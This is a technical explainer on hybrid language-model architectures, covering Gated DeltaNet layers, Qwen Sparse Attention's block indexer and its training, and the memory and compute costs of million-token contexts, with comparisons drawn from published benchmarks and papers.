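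FlashQLA is Alibaba's open-source library for this computation. Alibaba Cloud's *FlashQLA* compares it with the version in Flash Linear Attention (FLA), a widely used open-source library. On NVIDIA's Hopper chips, FlashQLA was two to three times as fast in the forward pass, which computes the outputs, and about twice as fast in the backward pass, which computes how training should adjust the parameters. FLA has since added FlashQLA as an option for GDN, according to FLA's download page, *fla core*.

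FLA ran each step as a separate kernel, a small program on the GPU, and most of these kernels spent their time moving intermediate results in and out of memory. Merging all the steps into one kernel would avoid these transfers, but the GPU could then work on only one piece of work per head and sequence, so a single long prompt would leave much of it idle. FlashQLA uses two larger kernels, with a step between them that lets the GPU work on several stretches of the same text at once.

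To start in the middle of a text, the software needs the state at that point. For many heads, it can begin with an empty state a little earlier, because decay makes the effect of the missing history negligible. Alibaba Cloud found that this works for 60 to 80% of heads, and that six to eight chunks of warm-up bring the error below the noise. At a common chunk size of 64 tokens, that is about 400 to 500 tokens. Most GDN heads therefore keep almost nothing from further back, and only the remaining 20 to 40% can carry information over long distances.

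These speedups apply only to the GDN computation. If that computation took a fifth of the total time, tripling its speed would shorten the whole run by about 13%.

Rounding errors are also a concern because every token updates the same state. Benchmark scores fell sharply when Merrill and colleagues ran their fine-tuned hybrid with standard software optimisations, but recovered when they stored the GDN state at 32-bit precision. They suspect that small errors build up with each update.

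### What Qwen's comparison measured

Qwen's published evidence for using GDN comes mainly from a comparison of three models. Each has 28 layers, 25 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones. The first uses full attention in every layer. The other two use it in every fourth layer and fill the rest with either GDN or sliding-window attention, in which each token sees only the 128 most recent tokens. The team trained all three on 400 billion tokens with a context of 4,000 tokens, then on 80 billion with a context of 32,000. The scores in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* are percentages:

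| Benchmark | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid | GDN hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.65 | 66.30 | 66.26 |
| MMLU-Pro | 37.59 | 40.67 | 42.82 |
| SuperGPQA | 21.76 | 22.45 | 23.45 |
| MATH | 49.40 | 45.48 | 53.98 |
| GSM8K | 75.13 | 74.22 | 77.07 |
| BBH | 63.78 | 65.88 | 68.72 |
| MMMLU | 47.74 | 51.33 | 54.83 |
| EvalPlus | 51.01 | 52.12 | 49.71 |
| MultiPL-E | 39.73 | 41.93 | 47.48 |
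| Average | 49.87 | 51.15 | 53.81 |

The GDN hybrid beat full attention on every benchmark except EvalPlus, a coding test. Its largest gains were on MultiPL-E and on MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test.

Full attention's last place is odd, because a head can reproduce a sliding window by learning to put its weight only on recent tokens. The scores probably reflect how much each design learned from 480 billion tokens, rather than what it could compute in principle. Most of these benchmarks also have short prompts, so they barely test recall over long texts. The team warns that the results do not show which component caused each improvement.

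A window of 128 tokens is also narrow, which may have made the sliding-window hybrid easy to beat. Merrill and colleagues tested GDN against a wider window. They started from Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with a 4,096-token window in three of every four layers, and replaced those layers with GDN. The new model, Olmo Hybrid, matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer.

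It also did better on long texts, scoring 76.9 at 64,000 tokens on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3 using the same method of extending the context. At 4,000 tokens it scored lower than Olmo 3, 92.8 against 95.8.

The advantage did not carry over fully to reasoning. After the first stage of fine-tuning, Olmo Hybrid scored 55.2 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and Olmo 3 scored 57.6. After the last stage, Olmo Hybrid scored 10.2 and Olmo 3 scored 20.4. Merrill and colleagues reused a fine-tuning recipe designed for Olmo 3, so the gap may come from the recipe rather than the architecture.

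### Whether the advantage lasts in wider models

Small experiments suggest that GDN may help less as models get wider. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compared GDN with softmax attention in blocks of increasing width. GDN's perplexity was 2.79 lower at a width of 128, 2.55 lower at 256 and 1.12 lower at 512, but 0.10 higher at 1,024. Two larger models of about 103 million parameters, one with each mechanism, had almost the same perplexity on another dataset, at 6.64 for GDN and 6.65 for softmax.

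The hidden state of Flash-Next has 2,560 numbers, well beyond the width at which the lead disappeared. But these tests used small models and short sequences, and they replaced softmax attention completely instead of keeping it in every fourth layer. They are a reason to doubt that GDN alone is better than attention, but weaker evidence about a mixture of the two.

Merrill and colleagues also found that their hybrids' lead over an ordinary transformer shrank as the models grew, though it did not disappear. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of test text, so lower is better. The lead was 0.078 at 60 million parameters and 0.013 at 1 billion.

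Their fitted curves nevertheless predict that the saving in training tokens grows with size, from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. Both can be true, because larger models improve more slowly with extra data, so matching even a small lead takes many more tokens. The 70-billion figure is extrapolated from models with at most about a billion parameters, but the 7-billion model does still show some advantage.

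There is no direct test on much larger models. Qwen's 25-billion-parameter comparison is encouraging, but only 3 billion of those parameters are active, compared with 71 billion in Qwen4-Max.

### What a fixed-size memory cannot do

The number of keys that can all be at right angles to each other is limited to the number of values in each key. Keys in Olmo Hybrid have 96 values, so a head can hold at most 96 unrelated associations without interference. After that, every new association disturbs older ones. The layer also has to select what to keep before later queries are computed. Full attention avoids this problem by storing every key and value for later queries to use.

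Merrill and colleagues tested this by asking small models to return one entry from a list of zeros and ones, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model with only GDN layers and the same write-gate range as Qwen was right 80% of the time with 64 entries and 67% with 128, while the matching hybrid made no errors.

Questions that need several lookups in a row are harder. To find the birthplace of someone's father, a model must find the father's name and then use it for a second search. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Eitan, Yehudai and Maron, 2026) proves a limit for a single block with one full-attention layer and any number of recurrent layers, such as GDN. To do two-step lookups in tables of $n$ entries, the block needs a capacity that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$. Capacity here combines the block's width, depth and numerical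 precision.

For a table of a million entries, $\sqrt{n}$ is only 1,000. One hidden state of Flash-Next holds about 41,000 bits at 16-bit precision, so the proof does not rule out such lookups in practice, although it does not specify the constant factor. The results from trained models are more worrying, because existing hybrid designs with a single block struggled with tasks that needed more than one lookup. However, Flash-Next has 12 attention layers, and later layers can use what earlier ones retrieved.

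*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a chain of $L$ dependent lookups that a model with $L+1$ full-attention layers can solve. A hybrid with $L-1$ full-attention layers cannot solve it, even with $2^{3L^2}$ linear-attention layers after each of them. For $L = 2$, one full-attention layer followed by 4,096 linear-attention layers is not enough.

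The theorem applies only if the product of the number of heads, their dimension and their precision is at most $n^{2^{-4L-2}}$, where $n$ is the prompt length. With $L = 2$ and a million tokens, this limit is about 1.01, so no real model meets the condition. The theorem shows that linear layers cannot replace attention layers in general, but it does not usefully constrain Qwen4-Max. A model can also avoid the problem by writing down each intermediate answer and reading it back.

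Recurrent layers are better than attention at tracking a situation through a long series of changes. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can follow such changes and then use the result for a lookup, which neither kind of layer can do alone under standard assumptions in complexity theory. But their proof uses a version of GDN that doubles $\beta_t$ in the erase term, which lets an update reverse the sign of a stored number, whereas Qwen's update can only shrink it.

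Sign reversal matters for parity, the task of deciding whether a text contains an odd or even number of 1s, because each 1 flips the answer. According to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), Grazzi and colleagues proved that linear recurrent networks with finite precision cannot solve parity if their updates multiply the state only by positive factors.

The restriction also hurt performance on artificial tasks. When small hybrids had to track swaps among five variables, the version without sign reversal was right only 36% of the time after 128 swaps, against nearly 100% for the version with it. The two hardly differed on ordinary text, where at 1 billion parameters the hybrid without sign reversal needed 0.667 bits per byte and the one with it needed 0.669. Qwen's simpler gate probably does little harm on typical text, but the proof that hybrids can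 do more than either of their parts does not apply to it.

### Why every fourth layer keeps attention

The attention layers are there to recover the details that GDN layers lose. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* calls one in four a good balance between efficiency and quality, and describes regular full attention as particularly important for long texts. It does not report scores for other ratios. Merrill and colleagues do, in bits per byte:

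| Share of attention layers | 190 million parameters | 760 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.950 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.724 | 0.674 |
| 25% | 0.891 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| 12.5% | 0.892 | 0.721 | 0.675 |
| None | 0.895 | 0.722 | 0.677 |

Using attention in one layer out of four worked best at all three sizes, but the hybrids' scores differ only slightly, and models in the same column do not have exactly the same number of parameters. Even the model without attention beat the transformer, so average scores on ordinary text are only a weak reason to keep attention. The recall test gives a much stronger reason, because a model can predict most text well and still fail to retrieve a particular number from a long document.

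Spacing the attention layers evenly also worked slightly better than grouping most of them in the middle, with 0.669 bits per byte against 0.672 at 1 billion parameters. Even spacing lets GDN layers use what one attention layer retrieved before the next attention layer retrieves more.

The attention layers in Flash-Next also keep rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode a token's position by rotating its query and key. GDN layers process tokens in order, so their state already reflects that order. Removing RoPE made little difference in Qwen's pre-training, but after post-training, the later stage that turns the model into an assistant, the model without it failed to stop writing much more often. Merrill and colleagues instead dropped RoPE from Olmo Hybrid, which raised its RULER score at 64,000 tokens from 76.9 to 85.0.

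Flash-Next used full attention in every fourth layer for most of its training. In the last stage of pre-training, the Qwen team switched those layers to QSA, so exact recall now also depends on QSA selecting the right tokens.

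## Qwen Sparse Attention: reading only selected tokens

Most of a long prompt is irrelevant to any one step of the answer. To copy a phone number out of a contract, a model needs the line with the number and perhaps a few other passages. Sparse attention reads only the relevant passages, but finding them can require checking every token.

### DeepSeek Sparse Attention and its indexer

QSA builds on DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2025. Each DSA layer has an indexer with its own queries and keys. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat Sparse Attention*, a paper from the Chinese technology company Meituan, give the score that token $t$ assigns to an earlier token $s$:

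$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{H} w_{t,j}\, \text{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

Here $H$ is the number of indexer heads, the weights $w_{t,j}$ come from the hidden state of token $t$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs its main attention only on them. The main attention therefore takes the same amount of computation for each new token, whether the text has ten thousand tokens or a million.

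The indexer is cheap per token. It typically has half as many heads as the main attention, each about a third of the size, and can run at 8-bit precision. But it scores every earlier token for every new one, so its total work on a prompt still grows with the square of the length. Zan and colleagues timed the two parts of a DSA layer during decode:

| Tokens in the cache | Indexer (milliseconds) | Main attention (milliseconds) | Indexer's share |
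|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.034 | 0.097 | 26% |
| 64,000 | 0.078 | 0.097 | 45% |
| 128,000 | 0.154 | 0.100 | 61% |
| 256,000 | 0.302 | 0.102 | 75% |
| 1 million | 0.930 | 0.102 | 90% |

Prefill has the same problem. *ADIndex* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the indexer took 54.2% of all GPU time in prefill at 128,000 tokens. Part of that time goes to picking out the highest scores. On Meituan's chips, this took longer than computing the scores, because the fast matrix units can't sort.

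### How QSA selects tokens

QSA's indexer scores short blocks of neighbouring tokens instead of single tokens. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives the procedure for Flash-Next.

The indexer first multiplies the hidden state $x_i$ of each token by learned matrices to get $H$ queries and one key:

$$\hat q_i^h = \text{RMSNorm}(W_Q^h x_i), \qquad k_i = W_K x_i$$

Flash-Next has four query heads, which all share the single key. Queries and keys have 128 numbers each.

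The indexer then divides the text into blocks of $r$ tokens and averages the keys in each. Block $b$ starts at position $p_b = b \cdot r$, counting from zero:

$$\hat k_b = \text{RMSNorm}\left(\frac{1}{r} \sum_{j=p_b}^{p_b+r-1} k_j\right)$$

Only after averaging does it add positions, by applying RoPE to 64 of the 128 numbers. The query keeps its own position $i$, and the block gets the position of its first token:

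$$q_i^h = \text{RoPE}(\hat q_i^h,\, i), \qquad \bar k_b = \text{RoPE}(\hat k_b,\, p_b)$$

The indexer averages keys before applying RoPE. If it averaged them afterward, even keys that started out identical would point in different directions and partly cancel out.

Each block's score is the sum over the heads:

$$I_{ib} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{ReLU}(q_i^h \cdot \bar k_b) \quad \text{if } p_b + r - 1 \le i, \text{ and } -\infty \text{ otherwise}$$

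Unlike DSA, QSA does not weight the heads separately. The ReLU sets negative products to zero, so one head's mismatch cannot cancel another head's match. If the four products are 3, −5, 0.5 and −1, the block scores 3.5, whereas a plain sum would give −2.5. The condition on the right excludes incomplete blocks, since their averages would include tokens after the current one.

With a budget of $K$ tokens, the layer keeps the $K_B = \lceil K/r \rceil$ blocks with the highest scores, a set called $\mathcal{B}_i$. It expands them back into tokens and adds whatever tokens the unfinished last block already has:

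$$S_i = \text{Expand}(\mathcal{B}_i) \cup \left\{ r \left\lfloor \tfrac{i+1}{r} \right\rfloor, \dots, i \right\}$$

Finally, the main attention runs only on the tokens in $S_i$, and its softmax weights sum to one over that set. LMSYS point out that the averaged keys are used only for the search. The main attention uses the original keys and values, so the digits of a retrieved phone number aren't averaged with neighbouring tokens.

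Averaging can still hide a relevant token from the search. Suppose one key in a block of $r$ keys matches the query perfectly and the others are at right angles to it and to each other. After normalisation, the averaged key matches the query only $1/\sqrt{r}$ as well as the single key would. This fraction is 0.5 for blocks of four tokens and about 0.09 for blocks of 128. Smaller blocks therefore make the search more sensitive but require more computation.

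### A prompt of a million tokens

Flash-Next uses $r = 4$ and $K = 2{,}048$. Suppose it has read 1,000,002 tokens. The indexer scores 250,000 complete blocks and keeps 512 of them, or about 0.2%. Those blocks contain 2,048 tokens, and the unfinished block adds two, so the main attention reads 2,050 tokens. It can never read more than 2,051.

Raschka, who documents model architectures on his website, lists the same four-token blocks and limit of 512, taken from Flash-Next's released configuration. LMSYS uses both values in its software. These values are for Flash-Next, and Qwen4-Max may use different ones.

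Over a whole prompt of $n$ tokens, the indexer scores about $n^2/2r$ blocks, and the main attention processes about $nK$ pairs of tokens. With Flash-Next's settings, this gives:

| Prompt length | Pairs compared by full attention | Blocks scored by QSA | Pairs QSA then attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 million | 12.5 million | 18 million |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 1.25 billion | 0.2 billion |
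| 1 million | 500 billion | 125 billion | 2 billion |

DSA's indexer would score as many token pairs as full attention compares. QSA's indexer does a quarter of the work of DSA's, but its work still grows quadratically with context length. When the context grows from 100,000 tokens to a million, QSA's main attention does ten times as much work, while its indexer does a hundred times as much.

Zan and colleagues' timings give a rough estimate of how much this helps. Dividing their million-token indexer time by four gives 0.23 milliseconds, which would cut the time for the whole layer from 1.03 milliseconds to about 0.33. The indexer would still account for 70% of that, and would start to take longer than the main attention at around 400,000 tokens. LMSYS put this crossover much earlier in Flash-Next, at a few thousand tokens, but give no timings for it. The main attention in Meituan's test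 was slow because it fetched scattered tokens one by one, which would make the indexer look faster by comparison.

DeepSeek's newer V4 models also reduce the number of entries the indexer scores by a factor of four. In the NVIDIA paper *AttentionIndex*, Park and Hwu (2026) found that selection still took 53% of prefill time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash at a million tokens. *SPIN* (2026) describes the V4 indexer as a major contributor to decode delay from 512,000 tokens up. Fourfold compression alone therefore seems insufficient to keep selection fast at a million tokens, though Flash-Next should spend less total time on indexing because only a quarter of its layers need an indexer.

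### Training the indexer and then the model

The Qwen team trains the indexer to imitate full attention, which the model already has by the time continued pre-training starts. The ordinary next-token loss cannot train the indexer directly because a slightly higher score usually leaves the selection unchanged, so the loss doesn't indicate which way to adjust the scores. Both stages use sequences of 256,000 tokens.

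In the first stage, the rest of the model is frozen and only the indexer learns. For each query, the team adds up the attention weights of all heads and rescales them to sum to one. This gives a probability $a_{ij}$ for every earlier token. To compare these with block scores, they take the largest value in each block and rescale again:

$$\bar a_{ib} = \max_{j \in \text{block } b} a_{ij}, \qquad \hat a_{ib} = \frac{\bar a_{ib}}{\sum_c \bar a_{ic}}$$

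Taking the maximum helps blocks with a single important token rank higher. Suppose the tokens in one block have weights of 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, and those in another all have 0.15. The maximum gives the blocks targets of 0.73 and 0.27, so the indexer learns to rank the first one higher. Averaging would give 0.4 and 0.6, which reverses the order. The drawback of using the maximum is that the second block ranks lower even though it holds more of the total attention.

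The indexer's loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For $N$ queries it is

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \sum_b \hat a_{ib} \ln \frac{\hat a_{ib}}{\text{Softmax}(I_i)_b}$$

The loss covers only complete blocks. This stage lasts 1,000 steps of eight sequences each, about 2 billion tokens in all, at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$.

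In the second stage, the team switches on the selection and trains the whole model for 8,000 steps. Each step has 96 sequences, for roughly 200 billion tokens in total, and the learning rate is forty times lower, at $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$. The model keeps learning to predict the next token, but its attention layers now attend only to the selected tokens. The indexer keeps its KL loss, now calculated only over the selected blocks, with the target probabilities rescaled to sum to one over them. This avoids computing full attention, but the loss no longer corrects the indexer when it wrongly leaves out a block.

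The second stage is necessary. In tests on a model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, scores on the long-context benchmark RULER dropped clearly when the team used the indexer straight after the first stage. Brief joint training restored them to the level of full attention. The indexer therefore doesn't reproduce full attention perfectly, and the rest of the model has to adapt to the tokens it selects.

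The exact time of the switch may matter less. Zan and colleagues converted one model to sparse attention at the start of training on 128,000-token sequences and another late in training on 512,000-token sequences. The two models scored 58.96 and 59.02, respectively, on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, compared with 58.50 for full attention.

### Quality compared with full attention

During the second stage, Flash-Next's loss with QSA stayed within about 0.0001 of the loss with full attention. The Qwen team then compared the two versions on standard benchmarks:

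| Benchmark | Full attention | QSA |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 72.9 | 73.7 |
| SuperGPQA | 51.7 | 52.1 |
| MATH | 69.8 | 71.6 |
| GSM8K | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| BBH | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMMLU | 81.8 | 81.1 |
| EvalPlus | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| MultiPL-E | 78.4 | 79.8 |
| Average | 75.9 | 76.8 |

QSA scored higher on seven of the eight, but this is not evidence that it selects tokens well. When a text has fewer than 2,048 tokens, QSA selects all of them, so it works exactly like full attention. Most of these questions are probably that short, or not much longer. The gaps in score more likely come from small differences in training or from chance. The table shows that the switch did no general damage to the model.

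Results on long-context tests do depend on which tokens QSA selects. On those tests, QSA performed about as well as full attention up to 256,000 tokens and better beyond that.

The team also compared QSA with IndexShare, which saves indexer work by having neighbouring attention layers use the same selection. On the 35-billion-parameter test model, QSA matched full attention on RULER with an estimated quarter of the indexer delay, while IndexShare scored below full attention even at half the delay. Sharing is harder in Qwen's design because three GDN layers separate consecutive attention layers, so their selections have less in common.

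### Kernel speedups and whole-model speedups

At a million tokens, QSA's attention module, including the indexer, ran 7.6 times as fast as full attention in prefill and 4.9 times as fast in decode. The prefill test processed one prompt in chunks of 16,000 tokens. The decode test ran four conversations at once, with three extra predicted tokens each. QSA was already faster at 64,000 tokens, and the speedup grew with context length.

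Decoding speeds up by much less than the reduction in data read. At 16-bit precision, full attention in Flash-Next reads about 2 gigabytes of keys and values per layer for a conversation of a million tokens. QSA reads about 64 megabytes of averaged keys, plus at most 17 megabytes for the tokens that four queries select, which is about a twenty-fifth as much data in total. Much of the remaining time probably goes to sorting 250,000 scores and collecting tokens scattered across memory. Zan and colleagues found both to be slow in DSA, where fetching single tokens used only about 4.5% of the available memory bandwidth. QSA fetches four neighbouring tokens at a time, which should help somewhat.

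The whole model speeds up less than its attention module, because QSA does nothing for the experts, the GDN layers or the communication between chips. If attention took half of the prefill time, making it 7.6 times as fast would make the whole prefill only

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/7.6} \approx 1.8$$

times as fast. If attention took 80% of the time, the figure would be 3.3. The share depends on the length of the prompt, and Flash-Next has attention in only 12 of its 48 layers.

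Other designs also speed up the full model less than the part they optimize. Zhang, Xiao and Zhang (2026), in *LongCat Recall Sparse Attention*, made the selection step 4.7 times as fast as DSA's at a million tokens, but the full model ran only 1.9 to 2.0 times as fast. Qi and colleagues report that their prefill kernel sped up 6.2-fold at 256,000 tokens, and the served model 1.5-fold at 128,000.

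### Other designs for the same problem

Several companies start from the same budget of about 2,048 tokens per query but spend it differently.

| Design | What the indexer scores | What the main attention reads |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | Every token | 2,048 single tokens |
| QSA in Flash-Next | Averages of 4 tokens | 512 blocks of 4 tokens, plus up to 3 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Compressed entries, one for every 4 tokens | 512 compressed entries |
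| MiniMax | Every token, keeping the best score in each block of 128 | 16 blocks of 128 tokens |
| LongCat | Every token outside the fixed part | The first 16 tokens, the last 1,024 and about 1,000 selected ones |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses the same values as QSA, four and 512, but its main attention reads the compressed entries. QSA reads the original tokens instead, so it keeps more detail but has to store all of them.

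MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, uses far larger blocks, of 128 tokens each. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose this size in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* because the chip can load a large block once and use it for all the queries that selected it. The indexer scores every token and gives each block its highest token score, so one strong match is enough to select the block. At a million tokens, it then has to sort only about 7,800 blocks, compared with QSA's 250,000. But to read one relevant token, the model must also read the other 127 in its block. One of the 16 selected blocks is always the current one, which leaves 15 for the rest of the text, while QSA can read from 512 separate places.

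MiniMax partly makes up for this by letting each group of attention heads choose its own blocks, whereas QSA makes one choice for the whole layer. On a model with 109 billion parameters, Lai and colleagues found quality on par with full attention. At a million tokens, prefill was 14.2 times as fast as with full attention, and decode was 7.6 times as fast. These speedups are larger than Qwen's, but they were measured on different models and against different full-attention software, so they don't show that MiniMax's design is faster.

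Meituan's LongCat models keep DSA's token-level selection and make it more efficient in three ways. First, half the token budget goes to a fixed set, the first 16 tokens and the most recent 1,024, which the chip can read in one piece. In a test on texts of 8,000 tokens, the first and most recent tokens received about 83% of all attention, so little of this half is wasted. Second, pairs of attention layers share one indexer, which is trained to match both layers. Third, for prompts of 256,000 tokens or more, a coarse search narrows the text to 1,024 pages of 128 tokens before the indexer scores individual tokens.

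The coarse search needs no training, but it lowered the score of a 69-billion-parameter LongCat model on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 68.2 to 65.2. It also slowed indexing at 128,000 tokens and below, because the pages it kept already covered the whole text.

The papers of autumn 2026 mostly try to speed up existing DSA indexers. They take quite different routes:

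- Zhang and colleagues group keys that point in similar directions instead of keys that stand next to each other. A query first compares itself with the average of each group of eight, then scores single tokens in the most promising pages. Park and Hwu use a similar index, regroup the keys as the text grows, and reach 1.3 to 1.8 times DSA's prefill throughput at a million tokens.
- Qi and colleagues let up to 16 neighbouring queries share one search. Such queries want many of the same tokens. Sixteen selections of 2,048 could cover 32,768 different tokens, but the largest number they found ranged from 4,486 to 22,688, depending on the layer.
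- Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-layer Indexer*, have each layer use the selection from the previous indexer, so that its own indexer can run at the same time as its attention. Combined with index sharing, this made decode up to 14.5% faster than sharing alone.
- *SPIN* uses the scores from earlier decode steps to predict which tokens the indexer can skip.
- *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* *(2026)* arranges the keys in a tree, so that indexing can grow more slowly than the square of the length. It reports little or no loss of quality in most models of up to 35 billion parameters, but its claims about tens of millions of tokens rest on a performance model.

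Qwen could add some of these methods to QSA, since a search over 250,000 averaged keys could also go from coarse to fine. Dilbaz and colleagues' method looks less promising because it depends on successive attention layers selecting similar tokens, and the IndexShare result suggests that Qwen's layers do this less.

### When the indexer misses a block

If the indexer leaves out a relevant block, the main attention cannot recover it. Suppose that the selected tokens would have received a share $m$ of the weight under full attention. Let $y_S$ be the weighted average of their values and $y_R$ the average of the rest. For a single head, full attention returns $m\,y_S + (1-m)\,y_R$, while sparse attention returns just $y_S$. The error is therefore

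$$y_S - y_{\text{full}} = (1 - m)(y_S - y_R)$$

When $m$ is close to one, the error is usually small. But if the skipped tokens contain the answer to a question, missing even a small share can matter. The layer also has no signal that tokens are missing, because its weights sum to one over whichever tokens it reads.

If QSA misses a relevant token, it can still select that token later. It keeps all the original keys and values, and it runs a new search in each of Flash-Next's 12 attention layers for every new token. A token missed in one layer can also be selected in another, but the model may already have written a wrong digit by the time the missed token is found.

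The Qwen team's evaluation of QSA covers loss, task scores and speed, but doesn't report how often QSA misses relevant blocks. The close match in loss is weak evidence that few blocks are missed. If a model missed an important block on one token in ten thousand, and the loss on that token rose by a full unit, the average loss would rise by only 0.0001. In LongCat, for example, when four layers shared one indexer, the training loss stayed within 0.002 of full attention, but accuracy at finding a line in a text of 128,000 tokens was 82%, compared with 96% when two layers shared one.

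Zan and colleagues also examined one retrieval prompt of about 6,000 tokens. The tokens their indexer selected overlapped by only 56 to 66% with the 2,048 that full attention weighted most heavily, yet they received 95 to 98% of the attention, so most of the tokens it missed evidently mattered little. In the line containing the answer, the indexer selected 58% of the tokens on average, compared with 22% across all lines. However, a budget of 2,048 tokens covers a third of this prompt but only about 0.2% of a million-token context.

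Errors become more common as the context gets longer when the search uses block averages. Park and Hwu tested HISA, an earlier method that uses averages to pick blocks and then scores the individual tokens inside them. On the model GLM-5.3, with room for 8,000 candidate tokens, HISA found 83.9% of the tokens that DSA selected at a context length of 16,000 tokens, but only 41.8% at 256,000.

The effect on answers depended on the task. With three times as many candidates, HISA scored 62.6% on RULER, compared with 81.8% for the full DSA search. On LongBench-v2, which requires more reasoning, the scores were closer, at 61.0% for HISA and 63.8% for DSA. Grouping similar keys instead of neighbouring ones raised the RULER score to 77.5%.

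QSA also averages neighbouring keys, so it may make similar errors. These results don't measure its error rate, though, because HISA applies averaging to an indexer that learned to score single tokens. QSA's indexer learns with the averages from the start, and the rest of the model then trains on the indexer's selections.

Its blocks are also small, which matters more as texts get longer. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of attention on DSA's selected tokens that their search preserved, excluding the first and most recent tokens. Averaging over pages of 64 tokens instead of groups of eight lowered this share by 1.1 percentage points at 64,000 tokens and by 3.9 at a million. Reducing the groups from eight tokens to four raised it by 0.3 to 1.2 points.

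## Reaching a million tokens of context

For a million-token window to be useful, the text has to fit in the chips' memory, and the model has to process it with a tolerable amount of computation and be able to use what it has read. A service can accept a million tokens quickly and cheaply and still give answers that miss most of the information in the text.

### How much memory a long text takes

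Unsloth, a company that distributes compressed copies of open models, reproduces Flash-Next's settings from Qwen's model card. They are detailed enough to calculate the size of the KV cache. Only the 12 QSA layers keep a cache that grows with the text. Each of them adds 1,024 numbers per token, so at two bytes per number one token takes up

$$12 \text{ layers} \times 1{,}024 \text{ numbers} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 24{,}576 \text{ bytes}$$

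| Tokens | Flash-Next, with attention in 12 layers | The same model with attention in all 48 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 262,144 | 6.4 GB | 25.8 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 24.6 GB | 98.3 GB |

The 36 GDN layers need the same amount of memory at any context length. Each layer has 48 heads, and each head has a state of 128 by 128 numbers, so the states take up about 113 megabytes in total at four bytes per number. The QSA layers store about 113 megabytes for every 4,608 tokens.

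Sharing keys and values between query heads saves more memory than the GDN layers do. Each attention layer has 24 query heads but only two key-value heads, so 12 query heads share each set of stored keys and values. If every query head had its own set and all 48 layers used attention, the keys and values for a million tokens would take up 1.18 terabytes.

These savings let more people use long contexts at once. On a chip with 288 gigabytes of memory, Flash-Next's backbone takes up 125 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The rest has room for at most six conversations of a million tokens each, compared with one if all 48 layers had attention.

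QSA itself doesn't shrink the cache, because each new token may need different blocks. The indexer's averaged keys even add about 0.8 gigabytes at a million tokens.

Alibaba hasn't disclosed the numbers needed to do this calculation for Qwen4-Max. Each QSA layer with Flash-Next's dimensions would add about 2 gigabytes per million tokens, so a model with 24 such layers would need about 49 gigabytes for a million-token conversation.

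On a home computer, memory may run out long before the model reaches its context limit. The weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B alone take up 17 to 19 gigabytes when compressed to about three bits per parameter, even with the n-gram table on disk. Unsloth suggests using one of these compressed versions on an 18-gigabyte device only with a short context.

### How much computation it takes

Apart from the comparisons in attention, Flash-Next does about 12 billion operations per token, or $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ for a million tokens. Full attention would compare 500 billion pairs of tokens in each layer. With 24 heads of 256 numbers, each pair takes about 25,000 operations, so 12 layers would need $1.5 \times 10^{17}$, about twelve times as many as the rest of the model.

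With QSA, the indexer and the main attention together need about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations, which reduces the total for the prompt from about $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ to $1.4 \times 10^{16}$. QSA's measured speedup in prefill was smaller than this reduction, at 7.6-fold.

To read a million tokens, Qwen4-Max would need about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations for its 71 billion active parameters alone. Even if attention took no computation, that would be about ten times as many operations as Flash-Next needs.

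Qwen has been working on this problem for at least two years. In November 2024, it used sparse attention in Qwen2.5-Turbo to cut the time to first token for a million-token prompt from 4.9 minutes to 68 seconds, according to the announcement quoted in Willison (2024).

Users often send the same long text many times, for example when a coding agent works through a task. The provider can store the results of processing the text once and reuse them, usually charging less when it does. This is harder in a hybrid model because a GDN state mixes together everything up to the current point, while software can cut off a KV cache after any token. To reuse only the first 300,000 tokens of a longer text, the software needs a copy of the GDN states from that point. Otherwise it has to start from an earlier copy and reprocess the tokens in between.

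### How attention layers represent position

Without positional encoding, a query matches a key equally well wherever the key is in the text. Flash-Next's QSA layers encode position with RoPE. RoPE splits part of each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position.

Suppose a pair in the query starts at angle $a$ and the matching pair in the key at angle $c$. If the query is at position $m$ and the key at position $n$, the pair contributes

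$$|q|\,|k| \cos\big(a - c + (m - n)\,\theta\big)$$

to the match, where $\theta$ is the rotation per token. Only the distance $m - n$ matters, so the layer compares two tokens that are ten apart in the same way at the start of a text and 900,000 tokens later.

A single pair cannot measure distance reliably. If $\theta$ is 0.1 and both points start at the same angle, the cosine is 1 at distance zero, 0.54 at distance 10, −0.99 at distance 30 and 1 again at distance 63. A token 63 places back therefore gets the same cosine as the current one.

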